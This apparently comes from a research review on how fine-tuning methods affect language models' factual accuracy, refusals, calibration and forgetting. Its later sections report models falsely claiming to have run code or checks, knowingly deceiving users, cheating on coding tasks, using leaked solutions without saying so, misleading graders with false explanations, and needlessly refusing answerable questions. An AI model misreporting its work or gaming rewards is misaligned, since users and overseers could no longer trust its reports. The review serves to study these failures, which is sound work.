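When the preferred biographies came from documents and the rejected ones from memory, the model went from about 37 claims per biography to 48, and slightly fewer of them were true. DPO probably teaches the model whatever distinguishes the two kinds of answer. The model can learn to write as if it had looked things up, even though it has no way to distinguish which of the extra claims are true. When all the biographies came from memory and FActScore was used to select the pairs, accuracy rose by 3.7 points. That gain may be slightly overstated, since the result was measured with FActScore too.

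### Own answers in place of human ones

Lin and colleagues then used general instructions and a larger model, Llama-2 70B. They took 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written conversations, each with its best human answer. To get the model's own answer to each instruction, they showed it the five most similar instructions with their human answers and sampled ten replies, which they didn't filter for accuracy.

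They also trained a mixed version on the model's own answers to instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and on human answers to the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. A language model sorted the instructions.

| Answers used for SFT | Win rate against the model trained on human answers | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, Alpaca Fact | FActScore, FAVA |
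|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50.0% | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Own | 48.1% | 48.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 |
| Own for factual instructions, human for others | 51.2% | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |

The win rate comes from a GPT-4 judge on 805 instructions. Alpaca Fact and FAVA are two sets of factual requests.

The model trained on its own answers was more accurate than the one trained on human answers on two of the three tests, and no better on FAVA. On biographies, it made 6.2 fewer false claims and 1.5 fewer true ones. False claims made up about 80% of the reduction, as one would expect if the model had stopped making claims beyond its knowledge. But the original model, prompted with five example biographies, scored 53.1, higher than any fine-tuned version, and made far fewer claims. Training the model on its own answers seems to have limited the damage from supervised fine-tuning without making the model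 more accurate than it was before.

The full method adds a round of DPO on the model's own samples. One set of preference pairs ranks the samples by how well they follow the instruction. Another, used only for factual instructions, ranks them by the share of claims that a retrieval-based checker supports. The final model scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for a model trained with standard SFT and DPO, and the judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. For the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a long biography with many errors, and the new model wrote a shorter one. Both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung.

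### Ranking samples by accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had already used DPO this way on 7-billion-parameter models in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). Llama-1 wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people. For each of 150 medical conditions, it answered six questions six times each. The researchers compared every pair of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher accuracy score as preferred.

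They computed the score in two ways, with FActScore and with a method that used no outside information. In the second method, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question. For example, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello would become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 then answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

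| Model and training | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies: % true | Medical: true / false claims | Medical: % true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT on all samples | 13.8 / 12.2 | 56.8 | 10.8 / 6.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama-1, DPO with FActScore | 14.8 / 3.8 | 81.2 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama-1, DPO with agreement | 10.6 / 2.9 | 78.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama-2, SFT on all samples | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5 |
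| Llama-2, DPO with FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3 |
| Llama-2, DPO with agreement | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat (trained by Meta) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8 | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6 |

The SFT and DPO models learned from the same samples, so the improvement came from ranking the samples and training against the worse ones. Ranking by agreement also helped, which suggests that the model already had some information about which of its claims were unreliable. On biographies, though, training on this ranking removed some true claims along with the false ones.

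Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement, rating 58% of the claims in the Llama-1 SFT model's biographies as true, compared with 85% after DPO with FActScore. GPT-4 judged the DPO model less conversational than the SFT model on 31 of 40 questions.

The experiment tested training on a model's own answers only with Llama-1, which generated the answers for both models. No model was trained on human-written biographies, so the results don't show how human answers would have compared. Lin and colleagues also found that optimising for accuracy alone improved instruction-following much less than standard DPO did.

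Ranking whole answers also reinforces errors, because the preferred biography usually contains some false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) instead changes the scorer, combining several unreliable measures to choose between summaries. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to models that reason before answering. Its DPO baseline samples ten answers per prompt and drops any prompt without a suitable pair, which leaves about 3,700 pairs.

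### Why InstructGPT made up more after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's InstructGPT results seem to contradict all this, as one of Goldberg's readers pointed out. Labelers recorded how often each model made up information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. According to OpenAI, the rate was 41% for GPT-3, 8% after SFT on demonstrations and 17% for InstructGPT, whose final training stage was reinforcement learning on its own samples. These figures combine models of three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters.

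Goldberg's argument doesn't apply to closed-domain tasks, because almost everything in a good demonstration comes from the prompt. Imitating a careful writer should teach the model to stick to the article, and the fall from 41% to 8% is consistent with that. That fall isn't evidence about questions a model has to answer from memory.

The rise from 8% to 17% needs a different explanation, most likely the reward model, which learned which answers OpenAI's labelers preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A summary with an extra, invented detail can look more helpful to someone who doesn't check it against the article. If such a detail adds 1 to the score when labelers miss it and subtracts 3 when they catch it,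 including it raises the expected score whenever labelers miss more than three-quarters of such details. SFT creates no comparable incentive because it only trains the model to copy example answers.

The SFT model also trained longer on demonstrations. It made 16 passes through them, while the model OpenAI used as the starting point for reinforcement learning made two, with some pretraining text mixed in. InstructGPT may have made up more information partly because it was trained less to imitate careful writers.

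Lin and colleagues found a similar effect on questions that a model must answer from memory. They ran DPO on the 70B model trained on human answers, using pairs of its own samples ranked only by how well they followed instructions. The judge preferred the new model's answers 73% of the time. Its biographies were 22% longer, and the average number of false claims in each rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while true claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6. The model itself wrote every answer in these pairs, so training on a better-informed writer's answers can't explain the extra errors.

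Reinforcement learning mostly improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a common misconception. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic grader marked as true, with the percentage marked as both true and informative in brackets.

| Model size | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 32.4 (26.7) | 29.7 (28.5) |
| 6 billion | 43.6 (25.3) | 47.6 (46.4) |
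| 175 billion | 51.5 (27.1) | 71.2 (68.9) |

The order changed when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. At the largest size, 85% of the SFT model's answers were then true, compared with 61% of InstructGPT's. But only 21% of the SFT model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 32% of InstructGPT's, so the SFT model must have avoided most questions. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more likely to give a substantive answer, which produced more informative true answers but also more false ones on questions beyond its knowledge.

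### Copying a stronger model

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested Schulman's worry about training small models on OpenAI's outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from public websites and chat servers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

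Tests with known answers gave different results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The fine-tuned models had copied its style much better than its knowledge. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98–99% after fine-tuning. When Gudibande and colleagues asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improved on another, their best model gave a tidy list of differences, much like ChatGPT's, but the content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge can easily miss such errors.

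The drop on Natural Questions is weaker evidence of learned guessing than it looks. The test counts exact matches, so scores may have dropped because training on long conversations made the model worse at giving short answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the test. The test also doesn't separate false answers from refusals.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the argument against copying. ChatGPT's short answers must have included some facts that LLaMA lacked, yet training on those answers raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. They probably also gave LLaMA practice at recalling facts it had and at writing answers in the right form. The benefit of that practice outweighed any harm from the unknown facts, at least in the number of correct answers. No model was trained on LLaMA's own correct answers, so it is unknown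 whether those would have worked better.

### False statements in reasoning that ends correctly

A model that reasons before it answers may write many claims that no scorer checks. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after claiming that the mountain is in Arizona and then retracting this. They tested whether rewarding the correct answer also teaches the model the false claim.

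The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. Half of the runs used trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the other half used QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and stories, after further pretraining on those texts. Each run had 3,609 training questions. For each question that a model got right in some samples and wrong in others, GPT-4.1-mini took a false statement from the reasoning in one of the right samples, checking it against the story or web pages. As a control, the researchers collected false statements the same way from questions not used in training.

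They turned each false statement $h$ into a multiple-choice question, with $h$ and three plausible alternatives as the options. They then tested nine saved versions of the model, $M_0$ to $M_8$. If $M_k$ is the last version saved before the model trained on $h$, the memorisation score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{8-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{8} a(M_j, h) - a(M_k, h),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the model picks $h$ and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points.

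| Change during training | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a false statement from a rewarded sample | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Picks a false statement from an untrained question | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Picks "None of the above" when a rewarded false statement is an option | −8.19 | −6.27 |

Overall, recall of the rewarded statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the controls, and every model showed the effect on both datasets. In a separate test, "None of the above" replaced one of the alternatives, and it fell by an average of 7.23 points. The controls showed no consistent drop.

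Retracting a statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the average score was 3.83 for retracted statements and 3.91 for the others. After another pass through the data, the model generally recalled a statement as well as it had just after training on it. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14.

This happens because GRPO gives the whole sample one weight. If the final answer is right, training raises the probability of every token that led to it, including "Arizona". Each token's update depends on the text before it, so a later "wait, that's wrong" doesn't cancel that update. Right answers get the largest weights on hard questions, where they are rare, and Atmakuru and Goyal found that memorisation was generally strongest on those questions.

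It doesn't follow that training makes a model's reasoning less accurate overall, because wrong answers contain false statements too, and GRPO makes those less likely. If a share $p$ of the answers to a question are right, the average weight on a false statement $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid h] = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid h) - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Over many samples, training reinforces a statement on balance only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. But a particular false statement may appear only once. If each of the 16 samples contains a different false statement and only one sample has the right answer, training strongly reinforces the statement in that sample and slightly discourages the other 15. Atmakuru and Goyal tracked only statements from right answers, so they measured the reinforcement but not the net effect. After two passes, the models' accuracy on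 new questions had also risen by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA.

SFT on selected samples, as in STaR, should have a similar and perhaps worse problem, because it never trains the model against the false statements in wrong answers.

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that the multiple-choice test has limits. A model that picks "Arizona" from a list may never write it in answer to an open question. In the separate test, "None of the above" was the correct choice, so the true location can't have been among the other options. The test therefore shows that the model became more likely to choose the false statement over other false ones, but not that it would choose it over the true one. The researchers also measured the probability of the false statements given the original questions, which rose sharply after training on those statements, with no comparable rise for the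 controls. This measure is closer to normal use, but it doesn't count errors in the models' answers.

Some researchers have started to check each sentence of the reasoning, which would address the cause directly. Checking long reasoning takes a lot of work, and the checkers make mistakes. It is also unclear how to score a claim that the model later retracts. Penalising every false statement might discourage a model from trying out ideas and correcting itself, which is useful in mathematics and programming.

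### Author, content, style and scorer

These experiments often change several things at once. In the table, "content" means whether the training text contains facts the model lacks.

| Comparison | Author | Content | Style | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, 7B SFT: biographies with or without documents | Same | Differs | Similar | None |
| Lin, 70B SFT: human or own answers | Differs | Differs | Differs | People chose the best human answers; own answers unfiltered |
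| Tian, Llama-1: SFT or DPO | Same | Same | Same samples | Differs |
| InstructGPT: SFT or reinforcement learning | Differs | Similar on closed-domain tasks | Differs | Differs |
| Gudibande: broad conversations or short answers | Same | Beyond the model in both | Differs | None |
| Atmakuru: trained or untrained questions | Same | Similar | Similar | Rewards affect only trained questions |

Lin and colleagues' 7B experiment is the best test of how the content of training answers affects accuracy, and the effect after SFT was small. Their 70B experiment is closer to the choice developers face, but its result is harder to interpret because the human answers differed in more than content. They came from better-informed writers, but they also taught the model to write longer biographies, with about 48 claims each instead of 40. A model that writes more about obscure people will make more mistakes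 even if it already knew everything in its training data.

How the samples are scored has a clearer effect. Ranking them by accuracy cut false claims by more than half in the biographies Tian and colleagues tested. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, ranking them by how well they followed instructions raised false claims by about 30%. Both changes are larger than the difference between using human-written answers and the model's own answers in SFT.

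None of these experiments trained a model on human-written answers that contained only facts it already knew. Comparing such a model with one trained on its own correct answers of similar length would show whether it matters who wrote the answers when the content is the same.

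## Honesty about knowledge and abilities

A training set that contained only facts the model already knew would give it no examples of declining a question. People can't write the right refusals by themselves because they don't know which questions the model can answer, and training on the model's own responses doesn't help if the model never writes a refusal for a scorer to reward. Several methods therefore measure what the model knows first and then add refusals for the questions it can't answer.

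### Targets built from the model's success rate

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take questions with known answers and sample one or more answers to each from the model.
2. Record the share that are right.
3. If the share is high, use the right answer as the training target. If it is low, replace the answer with a refusal, or keep it and add a hedge.
4. Run SFT on the result.

A developer supplies the wording of the refusal, but the model's own samples determine which questions get one.

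In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. For the Benedict question, the target would be "Hubbard County" followed by "I am unsure". This still trains the model to state a fact it may not know, but also to say that it is unsure. They also tried replacing the answer with the expression of uncertainty, much as Kang and colleagues did with unfamiliar trivia questions.

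A single answer is a noisy measure of what a model knows. The table compares using one answer with sampling ten and marking the question "unsure" if fewer than five are right.

| Model's chance of a right answer | Chance of an "unsure" label from one answer | Chance of an "unsure" label from ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 63% |
| 60% | 40% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

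Taking ten samples per question nearly eliminates labeling mistakes on questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. For a question it answers correctly 40% of the time, the label is still close to random, and it would take about 100 samples to get the "unsure" label 97% of the time.

A variant of R-Tuning works without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy, which is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if they all differ. It then labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". In eight of 12 comparisons, this variant ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original method did. But it marks half of the questions as uncertain even if the model can answer nearly all of them correctly, and it treats a wrong answer as knowledge if the model gives it every time.

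*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more automated procedure that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Llama 3 writes a factual question about a passage from its pretraining data and then answers it several times without the passage. It then compares the answers with the passage and rates how informative they are. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes a training target. With this procedure, no person has to guess what the model knows. Because the model has seen each passage in pretraining, many of these refusals may cover facts that it stores but can't recall.

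The right label also depends on what the model can look up. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the same approach to models that receive retrieved documents. It trains the model to refuse only when its own knowledge and the documents together don't contain the answer.

### Needless refusals

A model that declines every question makes no false statements, so a test of abstention has to count both wrong answers and refusals of questions the model could have answered. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured wrong answers. They gave their models questions that had no valid answer because they contradicted common sense or mentioned invented concepts. The table shows how often the models declined questions from one of these sets, FalseQA.

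| Model | No fine-tuning | SFT on all the reference answers | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 10.0% | 2.1% | 87.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 24.1% | 6.0% | 95.9% |

R-Tuning greatly increased refusals, even though the prompt had told the other models that they could decline. Ordinary SFT (middle column) made two of the models less likely to decline but LLaMA-7B more likely to, and the same pattern appeared on two other sets of unanswerable questions. This complicates the argument that demonstrations teach guessing, because training on answers beyond a model's knowledge doesn't always reduce its refusals.

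These figures don't show how often models trained with R-Tuning declined questions they could have answered. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on the questions that a model chose to answer, but a model can raise that figure just by answering fewer questions. For example, the earlier model that knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly might, after training, decline 30 of the 40 unknown questions and 15 of the 60 known ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would rise from 62% to 83%, while its number of right answers would fall from 62 to about 45.

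The R-Tuning paper's main measure, average precision, is harder to game. It ranks answers by the model's confidence, and the score is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, R-Tuning and ordinary SFT scored almost the same on subjects that appeared in training. On other subjects, R-Tuning scored higher than SFT with LLaMA-13B (77.3 to 64.1) but lower with LLaMA-7B (74.6 to 78.1). Learning about uncertainty therefore carried over to new subjects in some cases, but not reliably.

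*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports that models declined far too often after training that replaced the answer with "I don't know" whenever a model's measured correctness fell below a threshold. It identifies conflicting labels as one cause. Two questions may look almost identical to the model, yet one keeps its answer and the other gets a refusal because their scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold. The model can't separate them well, so it also refuses questions it could answer.

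The labels can also go out of date, since developers usually measure knowledge before training and training changes it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on half-known facts also improved recall of some weakly known ones. A refusal written for one of those facts before training would train the model to refuse a question that it would otherwise have become better at answering. Measuring again between rounds would reduce this problem but would require more sampling.

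### How much confidence an answer needs

Whether a refusal is needless depends on the cost of an error. The threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, described earlier, extends to tests that also give credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" scores $a$. A model with confidence $c$ in its answer expects $c - \lambda(1-c)$ from giving it, so answering pays when

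$$c - \lambda(1-c) > a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Under right-or-wrong grading, $\lambda$ and $a$ are both zero, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 and abstaining is worth 0. With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the same guess is worth $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the model should abstain.

| Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Answer if confidence is above |
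|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 0 | 75% |
| −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

A one-point penalty for errors creates the same incentive as half a point for abstaining, because adding one to every score in the first scheme and dividing by two gives the second. GRPO standardises the rewards in each group, so it would train a model identically under either scheme.

Developers can also use this formula to set the threshold of accuracy below which they replace the model's answer with a refusal. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, they should replace answers to questions that the model gets right less than half the time. A medical assistant might need a much higher threshold, and a tool for suggesting quiz answers a lower one.

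Most tests still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Search access doesn't change the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

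Kalai and colleagues propose adding the confidence threshold and the penalty to the instructions of mainstream tests. (For a threshold of 75% they list a penalty of two points, but their formula gives three.) If the threshold is secret, a cautious model may do best under one penalty and a bold model under another. Stating it lets a single model adapt to each case, and lets evaluators check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises. They call this behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to attach a probability to every statement, which they note can produce odd sentences, such as being "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

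Two OpenAI models show how much right-or-wrong grading can conceal. Kalai and colleagues give these results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, but a penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. The models differ in many ways besides how often they abstain, so the comparison shows the effect of the grading scheme, not of any particular training data.

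AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering 41 topics, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for abstaining. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. The new model abstained less and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. This would leave the net score nearly unchanged if about half of the additional answers were right. A user who gives wrong answers more weight than right ones might prefer the older model.

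### Reinforcement learning and refusals

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model less likely to decline questions, even if it often declined them before. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with maths problems made unanswerable by ambiguity or missing information. Standard RL reduced refusal rates on these problems by more than 80% in some cases, and the models confidently gave answers instead. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their appropriate refusal behaviour and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

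This probably happens because every problem in ordinary maths training sets has an answer, so declining never earns a reward. Unlike the model that never says "I don't know", these models produced refusals at first, and training selected against those refusals.

Recognising an unanswerable problem is also a different skill from recognising a gap in one's knowledge. The text of a maths problem shows whether it contains enough information to solve it, but the text of the Benedict question is the same whether or not the model knows the answer. A model could therefore learn to decline every incomplete maths problem and still invent a county when it doesn't know the right one.

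*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) addresses uncertainty more directly by giving a separate reward for "I don't know". Raising that reward reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Moderate values greatly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Some models first went through supervised training on abstentions, which could make them abstain more often when they should, if applied carefully. Combining this training with a reward for abstaining is close to what Schulman and Goldberg proposed.

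Open-ended requests often have no answer key, so developers rely on a reward model. Schulman's concern that people favor convincing answers applies in those cases, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) raises the same concern.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for abstaining requires the developer to choose a single threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a number $q$ between 0 and 1. With $r = 1$ for a right answer and $r = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

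$$R = r - (q - r)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A right answer with $q = 1$ scores 1, a wrong answer with $q = 0$ scores 0, and a wrong answer with $q = 1$ scores −1.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best number to report is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. A model whose answer has a 10% chance of being right receives 0.01 on average if it reports 10%, but −0.63 if it reports 90%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

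The choice of scoring rule matters. A logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can make deliberate failure attractive. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence in it scores 0, so on hard questions it scores higher than a model that tries to answer correctly.

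Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task in which a model had to predict the next of several numbered options. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon learned to answer nearly every question with a nonexistent option and zero confidence, which made its calibration almost perfect even though its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score had an accuracy of 34.4% and an average gap of only 0.02 between confidence and accuracy. Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is useful, or even attempting the task.

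Unlike a reward for correctness alone, RLCR can teach a model something even when all its sampled answers are wrong. A wrong answer with 20% confidence loses 0.04 points and one with 90% confidence loses 0.81, so training favours the less confident answer. This works only if the samples differ in confidence, because wrong answers that all have 90% confidence lose the same number of points.

The reward never makes abstaining better than a 10% guess, because the guess earns 0.01 on average and abstaining earns zero. The model learns to attach a confidence to the guess, and a developer can then replace any answer below a chosen confidence with "I don't know". *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, but draws on the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. A single confidence number per answer suits a short question but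 is less informative about a biography with 40 separate claims.

### Claims about actions and abilities

A model can also misstate what it has done. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model on messages by human staff, who write "I've checked your file" only after checking it. If the transcripts include the sentence but not the checking, then by the averaging result from earlier, the best imitator writes the sentence as often as the staff did. It does so even when it has no access to any file, which makes the claim false.

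The same reasoning suggests including the search and its result in each transcript, so that the model can learn that the sentence follows a search. For a model without access to files, a writer could change the sentence to "I can't see your file". This explanation of the false claims is only an inference from the theory. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with the records of what the staff did and one without, and count each copy's false claims.

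Even a model's own samples can contain false claims about its actions, such as "I ran the tests and they passed" when it ran no tests. A scorer that reads only the final message can't distinguish these claims from true reports, so selecting high-scoring answers would keep both.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce reports many such claims by an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often said it had run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It also defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce found the behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. This could be because reinforcement learning encourages it, but the two families also differ in other ways.

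One explanation Transluce proposes is that OpenAI's systems discard a reasoning model's private reasoning between turns. When a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, it can no longer see what it did and may invent a plausible account. Better training data on facts would not help much. The model would need either to keep a record of its reasoning or to learn to say that it no longer has one.

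Halstead and Westover describe a related failure in o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They asked it to work through a piece of code by hand, exactly as written, which was beyond its abilities. The model claimed to have done it, and in such cases its reasoning often indicated that it was knowingly deceiving the user. They suggest that the cause may be deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer. They also list other possible explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them.

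The best recent figures on false reports in a model's own samples come from Anthropic, which searched its models' RL training episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, it found such reports in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent models. The detector flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

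These figures show that models' own samples contain false claims about actions, but not how often those claims earned a reward or whether training on them led to more. Anthropic separately measured rewarded cheating, which it counted when a model's attempt to get answers or hidden tests succeeded and scored well. On a large group of coding tasks, the rate was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. But on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, at least a fifth of each model's episodes contained an attempt.

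In other tests, Mythos 5.1 often left out relevant information about its work. When a coding environment contained a leaked solution, the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. For example, when a system prompt asked it to say that the moon landing was faked, it sometimes did so after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false and judging that it would do little harm.

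Teaching a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge would not prevent this, because here the model has the knowledge. In July, Anthropic had reported a milder version, a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Its researchers also examined conversations that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some, the tool's output suggested that the model had made something up and internally represented it as made up. If that reading is right, part of the problem is what models have learned to report rather than what they can detect about themselves.

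False reports can also mislead the people who check the scores. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) tested Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that gave it a chance to cheat. Automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a fault in the graders. The code actually used different numbers from the ones the model had described, which changed what the solution did. peralice calls the findings tentative. If peralice had been choosing training samples based on the explanations, those solutions might well have been selected.

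## Generalisation and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model also affects its performance on tasks that are not in the training data. The model may apply what it has learned to new tasks or lose abilities it had before. Earlier sections dealt mostly with forgotten facts. Most research on whether training on a model's own samples improves generalisation or reduces forgetting measures skills instead, such as following instructions, arithmetic and writing code.

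### Answers in a familiar style

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that models often learned more from answers that a language model had written than from human ones, particularly on reasoning tasks. The usual explanation was that model-written answers contain more detail. Ren and colleagues identified another factor, which they call familiarity and measure by perplexity:

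$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token. If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; if it gives each a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Before fine-tuning, models had lower perplexity on the model-written answers than on the human-written ones, and training on the model-written answers also preserved their other reasoning skills better.

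Perplexity rises both when a familiar solution is phrased oddly and when an answer contains a step the model could not have taken, so it does not separate style from content. The term "model-written" also covers answers by other models, so this early result doesn't show that a model learns best from its own samples.

The best-known claim about generalisation is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which compared SFT and RL on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. Chen and colleagues cite it as showing that RL can generalise to unseen conditions while SFT is prone to memorising. That result is also about skills. RL and SFT differ in more than who writes the training text, so comparing them can't by itself show that the model's own samples cause the difference in generalisation. Research on forgetting has done more to separate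 these factors.

### Distance from the starting model

For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, separately with SFT and RL. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, not people, wrote the maths and chemistry answers used for SFT, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right result.

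A single SFT run might cause a lot of forgetting just because of a poorly chosen learning rate. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on maths. Using a larger model didn't help on the chemistry questions, where SFT had much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

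Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task:

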